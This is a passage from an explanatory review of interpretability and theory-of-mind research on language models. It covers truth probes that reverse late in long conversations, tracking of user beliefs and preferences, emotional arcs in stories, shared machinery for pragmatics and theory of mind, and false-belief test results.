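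The reversal seems to depend on model size. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4B version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it did only about as well as guessing on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't use it for the remaining tests.

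### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues think the conversation cues a role and the model's representations adapt to that role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model disagree about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swings back and forth with whichever speaker's turn the model is taking. If the conversation had just persuaded the model, we would not expect the margin to swing back each time the speaker changes.

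The role can also change late in a conversation. The researchers added a final exchange to the chakras script, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin then moved a good part of the way back but didn't become positive again.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. In two further scripts, a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about its subject. The other story was about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model reading it. It changed the margin more, but much less than the conversations did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since a story takes up one exchange and the conversations build over several. But both kinds of text contain many false claims, so exposure to false claims can't fully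 explain the conversations' effect.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether assigning a role is enough to change a model's representation of truth. The study used 15 historical personas, including Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 true and false statements, then applied them to false claims the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. With a system prompt describing the persona, the model gave the persona's identity every time it was asked. But neither the prompt nor a list of biographical questions and answers moved the probes' readings of these claims very far towards the true side.

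Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the probe scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Measured against scores without a persona, falsehoods that the persona would accept scored higher than falsehoods on the same topics that it would reject, but the falsehoods still scored on the false side of the scale.

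Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, whereas the Gemma experiments used the assistant's answers. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results with the statements in the assistant's turn. A more likely explanation is what the model has already said. In the chakras conversation, the model's own earlier turns argue for the disputed claims, whereas a system prompt tells the model who it is and the biographical answers don't argue for those claims. The reversal may depend on the model playing a character that has already taken a position on the question. Neither study tested this directly, but one could give Llama a long conversation in which it plays Darwin and defends the ether, and then apply the same probes.

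### Probes and steering late in a conversation

A less dramatic explanation for the reversal is that the classifier never isolated factuality. Adding opposite day to the training data rules out one confusion between what is true and what the model should answer. But the training data contained nothing like the chakras conversation, where the expected answers changed without any instruction to say the opposite. The direction could therefore still partly represent which answer fits the conversation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because Gemma scored 0 percent on the chakras questions, so the non-factual answer was always the one it gave.

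*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on simple factual statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4, but got nearly every negated statement backwards in layers 4 to 10. That problem disappeared in the middle layers, while Gemma's reversal persists in later ones, so the two can't have the same cause. But the result does show that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate on one kind of text and wrong about nearly all of a closely related kind.

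Gemma may still have a stable direction, even though one fitted direction reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one. Perhaps a classifier trained on many long conversations, including some in which the model gets carried away, would likewise find a direction that stays stable in Gemma.

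A lie detector fitted on short prompts could classify a false claim as true late in a conversation. Testing it at that point on a few well-known facts wouldn't help much, because true and false answers to general questions stayed separated while those to questions relevant to the conversation reversed. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a method that finds the direction without labels, by looking for consistent answers to yes/no questions. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

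The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, whose users normally assume that a dictionary entry means the same thing throughout a text. The meaning of a probe for a user's traits or emotions could also change over a long chat, although the Gemma experiments covered only factuality and ethics.

The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. The researchers fitted a direction that predicts whether the right answer is "Yes", using the token before the answer so that they could steer the model before it answered. Adding this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no earlier conversation.

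These interventions used a different direction and a different token from the margin experiments, so they don't show that the reversed factuality direction causes Gemma's wrong answers. The researchers also haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversal, and they tested only a few conversations.

### The emotional course of a story

Some representations should change as a text goes on, because what they represent changes. For example, a story may begin cheerfully, turn frightening and end well. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes sentence by sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. They did the research at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose post *Meandering on Manifolds* describes the study for a wider audience.

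In one of their stories, a boy named Samuel turns on an old lantern, falls into a hole and hears cries for help. He finds a group of frightened creatures trapped in a cave, clears the rocks from the entrance and makes friends with them. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They took an average over all eleven possible ratings i, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model gave to each, and divided it by ten:

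y = (1/10) Σ i · p(i)

The happiness rating dropped when Samuel fell, sadness rose when he found the creatures, and both changes reversed at the rescue.

The researchers regard these ratings as beliefs that the model updates with each sentence. In their account, which builds on a common view of how models learn from context, the text x so far gives each concept c a probability, and the model's output y is an average over the concepts:

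p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c, x) p(c | x) dc

They add that the concepts have a geometry in which sadness is closer to fear than to happiness. A story traces a path through this space as the probabilities change.

Asking about happiness might make the model work out how happy the story is. So the researchers also ran the model on the stories without any questions, saved the activations at the end of each sentence, and trained linear probes on them to predict the ratings. At layer 9, the typical error on new stories was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore contain the information behind the ratings even when the model isn't asked a question.

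However, these probes had no text-only baseline, and the same method predicted ratings for arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic, with an error of 0.11. The probes' accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a special emotional space.

The distances between emotions are better evidence. The researchers compressed the ratings and the activations separately into maps with few dimensions, then measured the distances between the six emotions on each map. The distances on the two maps correlated at 0.92. Those on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with distances based on human judgements of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Six emotions give only 15 distances to compare, so the exact correlations are not very reliable.

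Steering moved the story's path in the expected direction, but it also affected related emotions. For example, steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger. The effect was larger for emotions closer to the target emotion on the map (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.65). When the researchers steered with a probe's direction at one layer, later layers cancelled the effect, so they had to steer at seven layers together. Vectors made from the difference between two groups of stories worked at a single layer.

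Here the model follows the tone of the whole story, which Bigelow and colleagues count as a limitation. When the rescue happens, the story is happy even if a particular creature is still afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something different in Claude, a speaker's lasting emotional state, and couldn't reliably find it.

### Who left what in the garage

To follow a conversation about facts, a model also has to keep track of people and things. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests whether models detect when a small change of wording alters the situation that two speakers describe. For example, one speaker asks, "Did you leave oranges in the garage?", and the other replies, "I left the watermelons there." If "watermelons" becomes "oranges", the answer to a question about the oranges changes from no to yes.

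The researchers used seven kinds of alteration: negating a verb, replacing one object or person with another, swapping two of them, changing a number, changing "all" to "some", changing "and" to "or", and inserting something that contradicts common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap. Only some alterations change the right answer. The test has 500 hand-made items based on 77 conversations, and another 2,114 made semi-automatically.

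The main measure, robust accuracy, counts an item as correct only if the model answers the original and all its altered versions correctly. The table shows results on the hand-made part. The first four models are among the ten in the conference paper, and the last two come from the extended version, *PragWorld* (2025).

| Model | Original (percent) | Altered (percent) | Robust accuracy (percent) |
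|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 48.8 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.6 | 76.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 61.2 |

Vashistha and colleagues conclude that models represent conversations in a brittle way. The low robust accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the measure requires a model to answer an original item and all its altered versions correctly. The percentages correspond to 98 original items and 402 altered ones, or about four altered versions per original. A model that is right 80 percent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all five right only a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Llama-3.3-70B scored 61 percent, so its mistakes must cluster in certain conversations. It did only about two points worse on altered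 items than on originals, and slightly better when the alteration changed the right answer (81 percent) than when it didn't (79 percent), so it doesn't seem to answer altered items as if they were the originals.

Most models answered "no" too often. GPT-3.5 was right 94 percent of the time when the correct answer was "no" and 53 percent when it was "yes". It did especially badly on questions about people's states of mind. It answered "no" to all 90 questions about whether somebody was sure of something, although the correct answer to 57 of them was "yes". On questions about whether somebody knew something, it got 24 right out of the 49 where the correct answer was "yes".

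In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 66 percent of those that required working out what a word like "he" or "there" referred to, and 56 percent of those that didn't, so such words weren't the main difficulty. Longer conversations weren't consistently harder either.

The researchers also switched off the MLP in one layer at a time in some of the models. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell when they did this at layers 2, 9 and 16, and rose at seven other layers. They call these seven layers harmful and suspect that they encode shortcuts. But some of the layers may help with other tasks, or the small improvements on a limited set of questions may be partly chance. Fine-tuning on the semi-automatic items raised Llama-3.1-8B's robust accuracy from 49 to 59 percent.

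All these models are old and most are small, so the scores are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The test also changes a word before the model reads the text. In a live conversation, the old information stays in the text, and the model has to handle a later turn that corrects or updates it.

### A user's belief after a change of subject

Sometimes the conversation moves away from information that is still valid. Suppose a user mentions believing that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, talks about other things, and then returns to the wall. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, tested whether a model still represents that belief. This is one person's blog experiment on one small model, Qwen3-8B compressed to four bits per weight.

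Kamdar chose 121 claims that people often get wrong and had GPT-5-mini write 1,452 conversations. In each one, the user believes, rejects or is unsure about one of the claims, but isn't supposed to say so outright. After three to six turns on unrelated topics, the user asks a neutral question. He trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of that question and tested it on claims it hadn't seen. He trained another probe to predict whether the claim is true.

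| What the classifier predicts | Probe (percent) | Text-only baseline (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief, right after the first message | 93.1 | 86.4 |
| User's belief, after the other topics | 81.7 | 57.9 |
| Truth of the claim, right after the first message | 80.2 | 58.8 |
| Truth of the claim, after the other topics | 78.3 | 54.5 |

The user's belief remains decodable after the change of subject. The probe scores 81.7 percent (second row), compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three possible beliefs. But the model can still attend to the first message, where a classifier that only weighs words scores 86.4 percent. The probe's score could therefore come from traces of those words that attention carries forward, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has inferred the user's belief.

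To find out where the information comes from, Kamdar blocked attention from the last token to the user's first message, in every layer and head, and trained new probes. Accuracy for the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 percent, close to guessing, while accuracy for the truth of the claim stayed above 80 percent. Qwen apparently retrieves the user's belief from the first message when the claim comes up again, as in a lookback, instead of carrying it from turn to turn in a form the last token can use. Its representation of the claim's truth depends less on the first message, presumably because the final question brings up the claim again and the model can draw on what it learned in training.

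Kamdar points out that the blocking removes many routes at once and doesn't prove that no lasting record exists. It would also help to know the effect of blocking an equally long stretch of another message.

He tried to use the information to change the model's behaviour, but failed. He took the difference between the activations for users who believe a claim and users who reject it, and added it at layer 21. Even at high strengths, this didn't reliably change the tone or length of the replies. The differences for separate claims pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, so there may be no single direction that represents "the user believes this" across claims. Interchange interventions produced garbled text, which he attributes to a bug he hadn't found. The user's belief can be decoded in this experiment, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses it.

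### When the user changes their mind

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) ran a stronger version of the blocking test on eight models from four families. They used two collections of dialogues in which people look for things like hotels and restaurants, and the model has to turn their wishes into a database query. The right answer is clear because people state their wishes instead of hinting at their beliefs.

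Just before the model writes its query, linear probes can read which kinds of preference the user has specified, such as area and price, but the specific values are much harder to read. Three turns after the user named a value, probes identified it with 96 to 99 percent accuracy at the words that named it, but with only 18 to 31 percent accuracy just before the query. When the researchers supplied the name of the field, such as "area", accuracy at that point rose to between 62 and 94 percent. So the models seem to retrieve a value when it is needed.

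Blocking later tokens from attending to the words where the user gave the value lowered the share of correct values from 47–61 percent to 20–24 percent. Blocking other stretches of the same length changed that share by less than one point. Kamdar's experiment lacks this control. Replacing the activations at those words with activations from a matching dialogue that named another value raised the share of responses giving that other value from 9–12 percent to 58–67 percent. In this case, the models use the information that can be decoded from the earlier words.

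When a user first asks for a cheap hotel and later decides on an expensive one, the later tokens can't alter the activations at "cheap", so the old value stays there. The model then has to distinguish the current value from the old one. Probes choosing between the two values identified the old one at its original mention 87 to 90 percent of the time and the new one at its own mention 89 to 94 percent of the time. But a linear probe applied just before the query could hardly tell which value still applied, scoring 48 to 58 percent where guessing gives 50.

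The models' choices were sometimes much more accurate than the probe's. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that mention the same two values and differ only in a final cue about which is valid. Llama-70B chose the valid value in both dialogues for 72 percent of the pairs, and Qwen-7B did so for under 3 percent. The larger models evidently determine which value applies in a way that the probe can't detect.

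To measure how far an outdated value still influences the model, the researchers compared its support for the earlier value v₁ with its support for the later one v₂, given the dialogue H:

z(H) = log P(v₁ | H) − log P(v₂ | H)

They then blocked attention to the mention of v₁ and calculated how much z changed in 214 matched pairs of dialogues. In each pair, v₁ was still valid in one version, and the user had replaced it in the other. On average, z fell by 14.7 when v₁ was valid and by 6.3 when it wasn't, so an outdated wish still affected the models, but less than a current one.

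After a user changes their mind, the old value may regain influence as the conversation continues. At the turn where the change happened, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. This comparison covers only the original mention of each value, though, and by then a model might be reading the new value from a later turn that repeats it.

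Finally, Dokme and Heck examined wishes that the models left out of their queries in ordinary use. Qwen-7B left out 687. In 230 cases, a probe found no sign that the model represented that kind of wish. In 38, the probe found that the model represented it but indicated a wrong value. In 197, the probe found that the model represented the wish and didn't indicate a wrong value. The remaining 222 were unclear. Forgetting therefore explains only some of the omissions. A program that used the probes to correct the queries raised the share of exactly correct queries from 32 to 62 percent across five models, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 27 to 37 percent.

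## Whether social reasoning rests on shared machinery or on word statistics

Listeners sometimes have to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning. If Ana asks Ben whether he is coming to lunch and he answers "I have a report due at one", Ana will understand that he isn't coming, even though he hasn't mentioned lunch. Pragmatic reasoning also covers irony, as when Ben says Carla is going to love the new meeting time and means that she won't.

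To understand Ben's reply, Ana has to consider what he knows and wants. He knows when lunch is, and he presumably mentions the report to decline politely. Pragmatic reasoning therefore seems to need theory of mind. A language model might use the same internal components for both, or separate components for each. Or it might rely on patterns in the wording, for instance that people who mention a deadline after an invitation are usually saying no.

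### Scores that rise together

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested the functional integration hypothesis, which is that models share components between the two abilities. The rival hypothesis, functional specialisation, is that models use different components for each. Brain imaging suggests that the two abilities overlap at least partly in people.

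The researchers first tested behaviour by giving 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from 16 pragmatics datasets and 22 theory-of-mind datasets. The pragmatics questions asked, for example, whether an indirect reply means yes or no, or whether a comment is sarcastic. The theory-of-mind questions asked about people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. Models that did well on pragmatics also tended to do well on theory of mind, with a correlation of 0.68.

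This could simply mean that better models are better at everything. The researchers therefore compared how well two measures predicted a model's pragmatics score, after accounting for its size and type of training. One was its theory-of-mind score, and the other was its score on two general language tests, which involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind score predicted pragmatics better. But these two tests measure general ability narrowly, and a model's score in arithmetic or reading comprehension might have predicted its pragmatics score just as well.

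### Finding the components and switching them off

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the models using a method from neuroscience. To find the brain regions involved in theory of mind, researchers have people read two kinds of story that differ mainly in whether they involve someone's beliefs. In one of the new stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look first. In a control story, a printed bus schedule still shows an old departure time, which is outdated like Tom's information but is not a belief.

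The researchers ran such stories through 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. They recorded every unit, meaning every single number in each layer's output, at the last token before the answer. For each unit they then calculated

t = (mean on belief stories − mean on control stories) / (standard error of the difference)

They selected the units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1 percent of all units in the model, and set them to zero while the model answered the social questions. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that had responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

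They did this with 1,400 stories in four collections, which GPT-5 wrote, modeled on materials from brain-imaging studies. LatentBeliefs contains stories like Tom's. CommunicativeIntent contrasts irony and deception with literal or meaningless remarks. GameBeliefs contains questions about what a player in a game about dividing money believes, or how much money the player ends up with. MoralIntent contrasts knowingly harming someone else with accidentally harming oneself. The researchers combined the collections and applied stricter or looser criteria to get eight ways of selecting units.

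The integration hypothesis would have failed if zeroing the selected units had hurt theory of mind but not pragmatics. It would also have been weakened if zeroing the comparison units had done as much damage. If scores on the general language tests had fallen equally, the selected units would probably have been doing something more basic than social reasoning.

### Small effects, mostly from one set of stories

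On average, zeroing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 and pragmatics performance by 0.30. These effects come from a type of regression that normally uses a log-odds scale. On that scale, the drops are about 6 and 7 percentage points for a model with accuracy near 50 percent, and smaller for one that does much better or worse.

Most of this damage also occurred with the comparison units. The selected units did slightly more harm, by 0.06 for theory of mind and 0.07 for pragmatics. These differences are statistically credible but amount to less than two percentage points. The only prediction the data didn't support was that pragmatics would suffer more than general language. The estimated difference was 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41.

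The results also vary widely between collections, which the averages do not show. The table gives the results for four of the collections. Positive numbers mean a loss of performance.

| Stories used to select the units | Theory of mind: loss beyond comparison units | Pragmatics: loss beyond comparison units | General language: loss compared with the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
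| LatentBeliefs | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CommunicativeIntent | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| MoralIntent | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

GameBeliefs accounts for nearly all of the average advantage over the comparison units. The other seven ways of selecting units have an average advantage of about 0.01 for both abilities. GameBeliefs is also the only collection whose units clearly damaged general language. Its two kinds of question share the same stories, so the units may distinguish between the questions rather than between thinking about minds and about money. One question begins "Ben evidently believes that", and its counterpart, which calls for a sum in euros, begins "Ben will now have".

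LatentBeliefs provides better evidence for shared machinery. Its units mattered for both abilities, and the loss in general language was too uncertain to count as an effect. CommunicativeIntent is the collection closest to pragmatics, yet its units mattered no more than the comparison units, a result the researchers find puzzling. The task was to label a remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and many of these units are in the last layers, so they may just help to produce the right label.

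The shared components may not be specifically social either. In a further test on 13 models, the researchers zeroed the same units and asked the models what was in each of several boxes. For most ways of selecting units, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, performance fell more on this question than on any other kind, including analogies. The components that theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore include general machinery for tracking which thing has which property. This would fit the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, most of which would work just as well for plain facts as for beliefs.

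Zeroing 1 percent of the units is an imprecise intervention. In a 70B Llama model, it can remove more than 6,000 numbers, whereas the pointer that Prakash and colleagues isolated needed only 20 dimensions at one position. Zeroing can show that two abilities depend on some of the same units, but not that these units serve the same function in both. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

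### What a model can learn from text alone

Models may also pass social tests without reasoning about minds, by relying on which words tend to occur together. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far exposure to text can explain people's answers to the false-belief task. They tested 41 open models from five families on stories written for an earlier study and also given to 613 people.

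In each story, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it. The first character either sees the move or is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Twelve scenarios with 16 versions each make 192 stories. Every story mentions both places twice, and the order varies, so a model that always repeats the place mentioned last will be right only half the time.

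For each story, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, they depended significantly on what John had seen, always in the right direction. On average, the models favoured the right place 56.4 percent of the time, and the best model did so 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent accuracy for people.

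Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training had a significant effect of its own. But the best models had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest in the main analysis.

The researchers then used the models' log odds to predict people's answers. The best model's log odds explained 26 percent of the variation between stories. For all 41 models, whether John had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the model's log odds, so people are evidently more sensitive to what John knows than any of these models are.

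Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", whether or not that was correct. The effect in people was in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often introduces a doubtful or false claim, and that a learner can pick this up from how people use the word. Word statistics could therefore explain people's response to the verb, but not their full response to what John saw.

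"Word statistics" here means anything a network can learn from text. That includes a lookback, which is much more than an association between words. The study therefore measures how much a model can learn from text, not whether it takes shortcuts. The models had to complete a sentence without writing out their reasoning, and the study did not include closed frontier models, which may well do better.

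### Popcorn in a transparent bag

The case for shortcuts began with a dispute over GPT-3.5. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that recent models could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, making small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers.

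In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the word "chocolate" when completing a sentence about what Sam believes. "Chocolate" is the right answer only in the first row.

| Story | Probability of "chocolate" (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 99 |
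| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes on a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. It predicted that John would look in the basket even when Mark had phoned to tell him about the move. It also predicted that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

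Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine solves a hundred simple multiplications but fails on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, even though it is right more than 99 percent of the time. The comparison is fair if the altered stories test the same ability. But in the transparent bag story, the model also has to know that people can recognise what they see through clear plastic. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed this story step by step and concluded that models often fail because they don't make that inference. A model could therefore have a working procedure for reasoning about beliefs and still fail because it gives that procedure the wrong input.

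The transparent bag had some effect on GPT-3.5's answers. When the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 percent and "chocolate" 36 percent. Ullman had first reported the opposite because his prompt contained an extra space, which made "chocolate" the more likely answer. This sensitivity to a blank space is itself a sign of brittleness.

Later models do better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from training on the tests. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. It adds that the training data probably included these tests, and that large models sometimes fail when researchers reword a question about what one person thinks another believes.

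Results are more favourable on new stories with better controls. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses colour stories that a model can't solve by repeating the last colour, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes on them. However, those stories state who sees whom, so they don't test the everyday knowledge about plastic bags that GPT-3.5 had trouble with.

Models' internal representations are also brittle. Bortoletto and colleagues found that a model's representations of other people's beliefs shift when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. More recent intervention experiments give mixed evidence of this brittleness. The router for beliefs also worked with other verbs, but the lookback pointer occupied different subspaces in two sets of stories.

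### Predicting a partner without responding to them

A model might predict what somebody will do and then not act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they can't detect this. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another person's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. We normally expect people who can predict someone's behaviour to adapt to it too.

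In their test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how often the model correctly predicted the partner's next move, and how many points it gave up by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*_t is the reward for the best move in round t, and r_t is the reward the model got. Random play has an expected regret of 1.

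| Player | Correct predictions (percent) | Regret from actual play | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B predicted almost every time that its partner would play rock again, but its own moves did hardly better than random play. This resembles the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses, except that here the information appears in the model's own answers. The counting program did very well at both prediction and play without representing anybody's mind, so good play doesn't show that a model has a theory of mind.

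All these language models are old, and Riemer and colleagues report that Llama-3 performs better, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Their criticism of the benchmarks doesn't depend on these scores, though, because a test that measures only a model's predictions can't show whether the model will act on them.

Benchmark accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model arrives at its answers. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained models on theory-of-mind questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to write out who believed what. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also became accurate, but their written reasoning became shorter and lost much of its meaning. Training on example answers, without teaching step-by-step reasoning, worked about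 as well. The paper concludes that models may be able to solve the benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mind. They may still track beliefs in their activations, though, as the models in the lookback experiments did when they answered directly.

### Random stories and a 2026 frontier model

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses a program called StorySim to generate unfamiliar test stories. The program fixes a few key events, such as who meets whom and where they go next, and fills in the rest at random. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered every question about the classic Sally-Anne story correctly. On random stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 percent. This suggests that familiarity with the classic story helped, although the random stories may also be harder to follow.

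The study's 2026 revision included GPT-5.4, then a frontier model, which the researchers tested in March of that year. Each model read 100 stories, each with 100 events, in which people move between rooms and can see where others go only if they are in the same room. The models then answered a question such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The researchers also asked a matching question about events, which has the same answer, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room with her.

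All the models did worse on the belief questions than on the event questions. GPT-5.4 got 81 of the 100 event questions right, but its score on the belief questions was only 9 percent away from that of GPT-4, which is about three years older. Twelve students who answered belief questions about StorySim stories averaged 96 percent, but their task was not exactly the same.

The event question identifies the moment that matters, while the belief question requires the model to find it among a hundred events, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning about minds. GPT-5.4 also answered ten belief questions correctly after getting the matching event question wrong, so following the events, at least as the event question measures it, isn't necessary for getting the belief right.

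The errors don't point to a single shortcut. Getachew and Saparov found no clear evidence that the models they examined tended to name the room where Alice actually was, especially when she had moved there recently, as would be expected if the models ignored what Bob could see. GPT-4's most common failure was to say that the story didn't contain enough information, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space while retracing everyone's steps. When the models did name a wrong room, it was most often the one where the characters had first met. OpenAI's o3-mini made this mistake particularly often on questions about what one person thinks another believes, although it was the best model on questions about a single person's belief.

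## Whether this processing counts as understanding

Some models can say what a person wrongly believes, and researchers can partly trace how the models reach the answer. Whether such a model understands the person depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers and psychologists disagree about. A story from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* can serve as a test case for these accounts, because researchers know how models answer it and something about the computation that produces the answers.

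In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Models with 7 billion parameters correctly complete "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue", and they switch to "red" if Carol sees Ben instead. The value slot holds the colour, and when a text states both a belief and the facts, a router selects between them.

### The same answer or the same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose people observe an action A and attribute a mental state M to the person who did it, using some computation f. A model given the same action attributes M′, using its own computation f′:

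M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

Asking whether a language model has theory of mind can mean asking whether its answers about mental states match people's, or whether it computes those answers the way people do. Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most denials rest on evidence that the computations differ, so the claims and denials can both be true.

Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate the gap between passing a test and having the ability it is meant to measure. In the mirror test, a child or an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but the robot would not recognise anything.

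On the cup story and others like it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes, so their answers are the ones we would expect from people. The controls also rule out some simple versions of f′, such as repeating the last colour. But showing that f′ equals f requires knowing f, and psychologists haven't agreed on it. According to one proposal, people have a theory of how mental states cause actions and run it backwards:

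P(M | A) ∝ P(A | M) × P(M)

If Carol fetches blue paint to cover a scratch on a cup, we infer that she thinks the cup is blue. Some psychologists think we reason that she would probably do this if she thought so and probably wouldn't otherwise. Others think we imagine what we would do ourselves, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state.

The cup story can't distinguish these proposals. It describes what Carol saw but never shows her acting, so a model only has to infer her belief from what she saw. Even a complete account of the value slot wouldn't explain how models infer beliefs from behaviour.

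Hu and colleagues favour comparing computations, partly because no set of tests can cover everything people do with theory of mind. They also warn that developers can update a closed model on published test questions. This raises its scores without changing its method, just as someone can get more multiplications right by adding the ones they missed to a list of answers. A model can also answer correctly from general knowledge. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. The cup story avoids this problem because a cup can be any colour.

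Failures can also be misleading, because a wrong answer may come from the extra difficulty of an altered story. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories like the one with the transparent popcorn bag, although models did worse still.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what the model connects, and they don't require a model to compute as people do.

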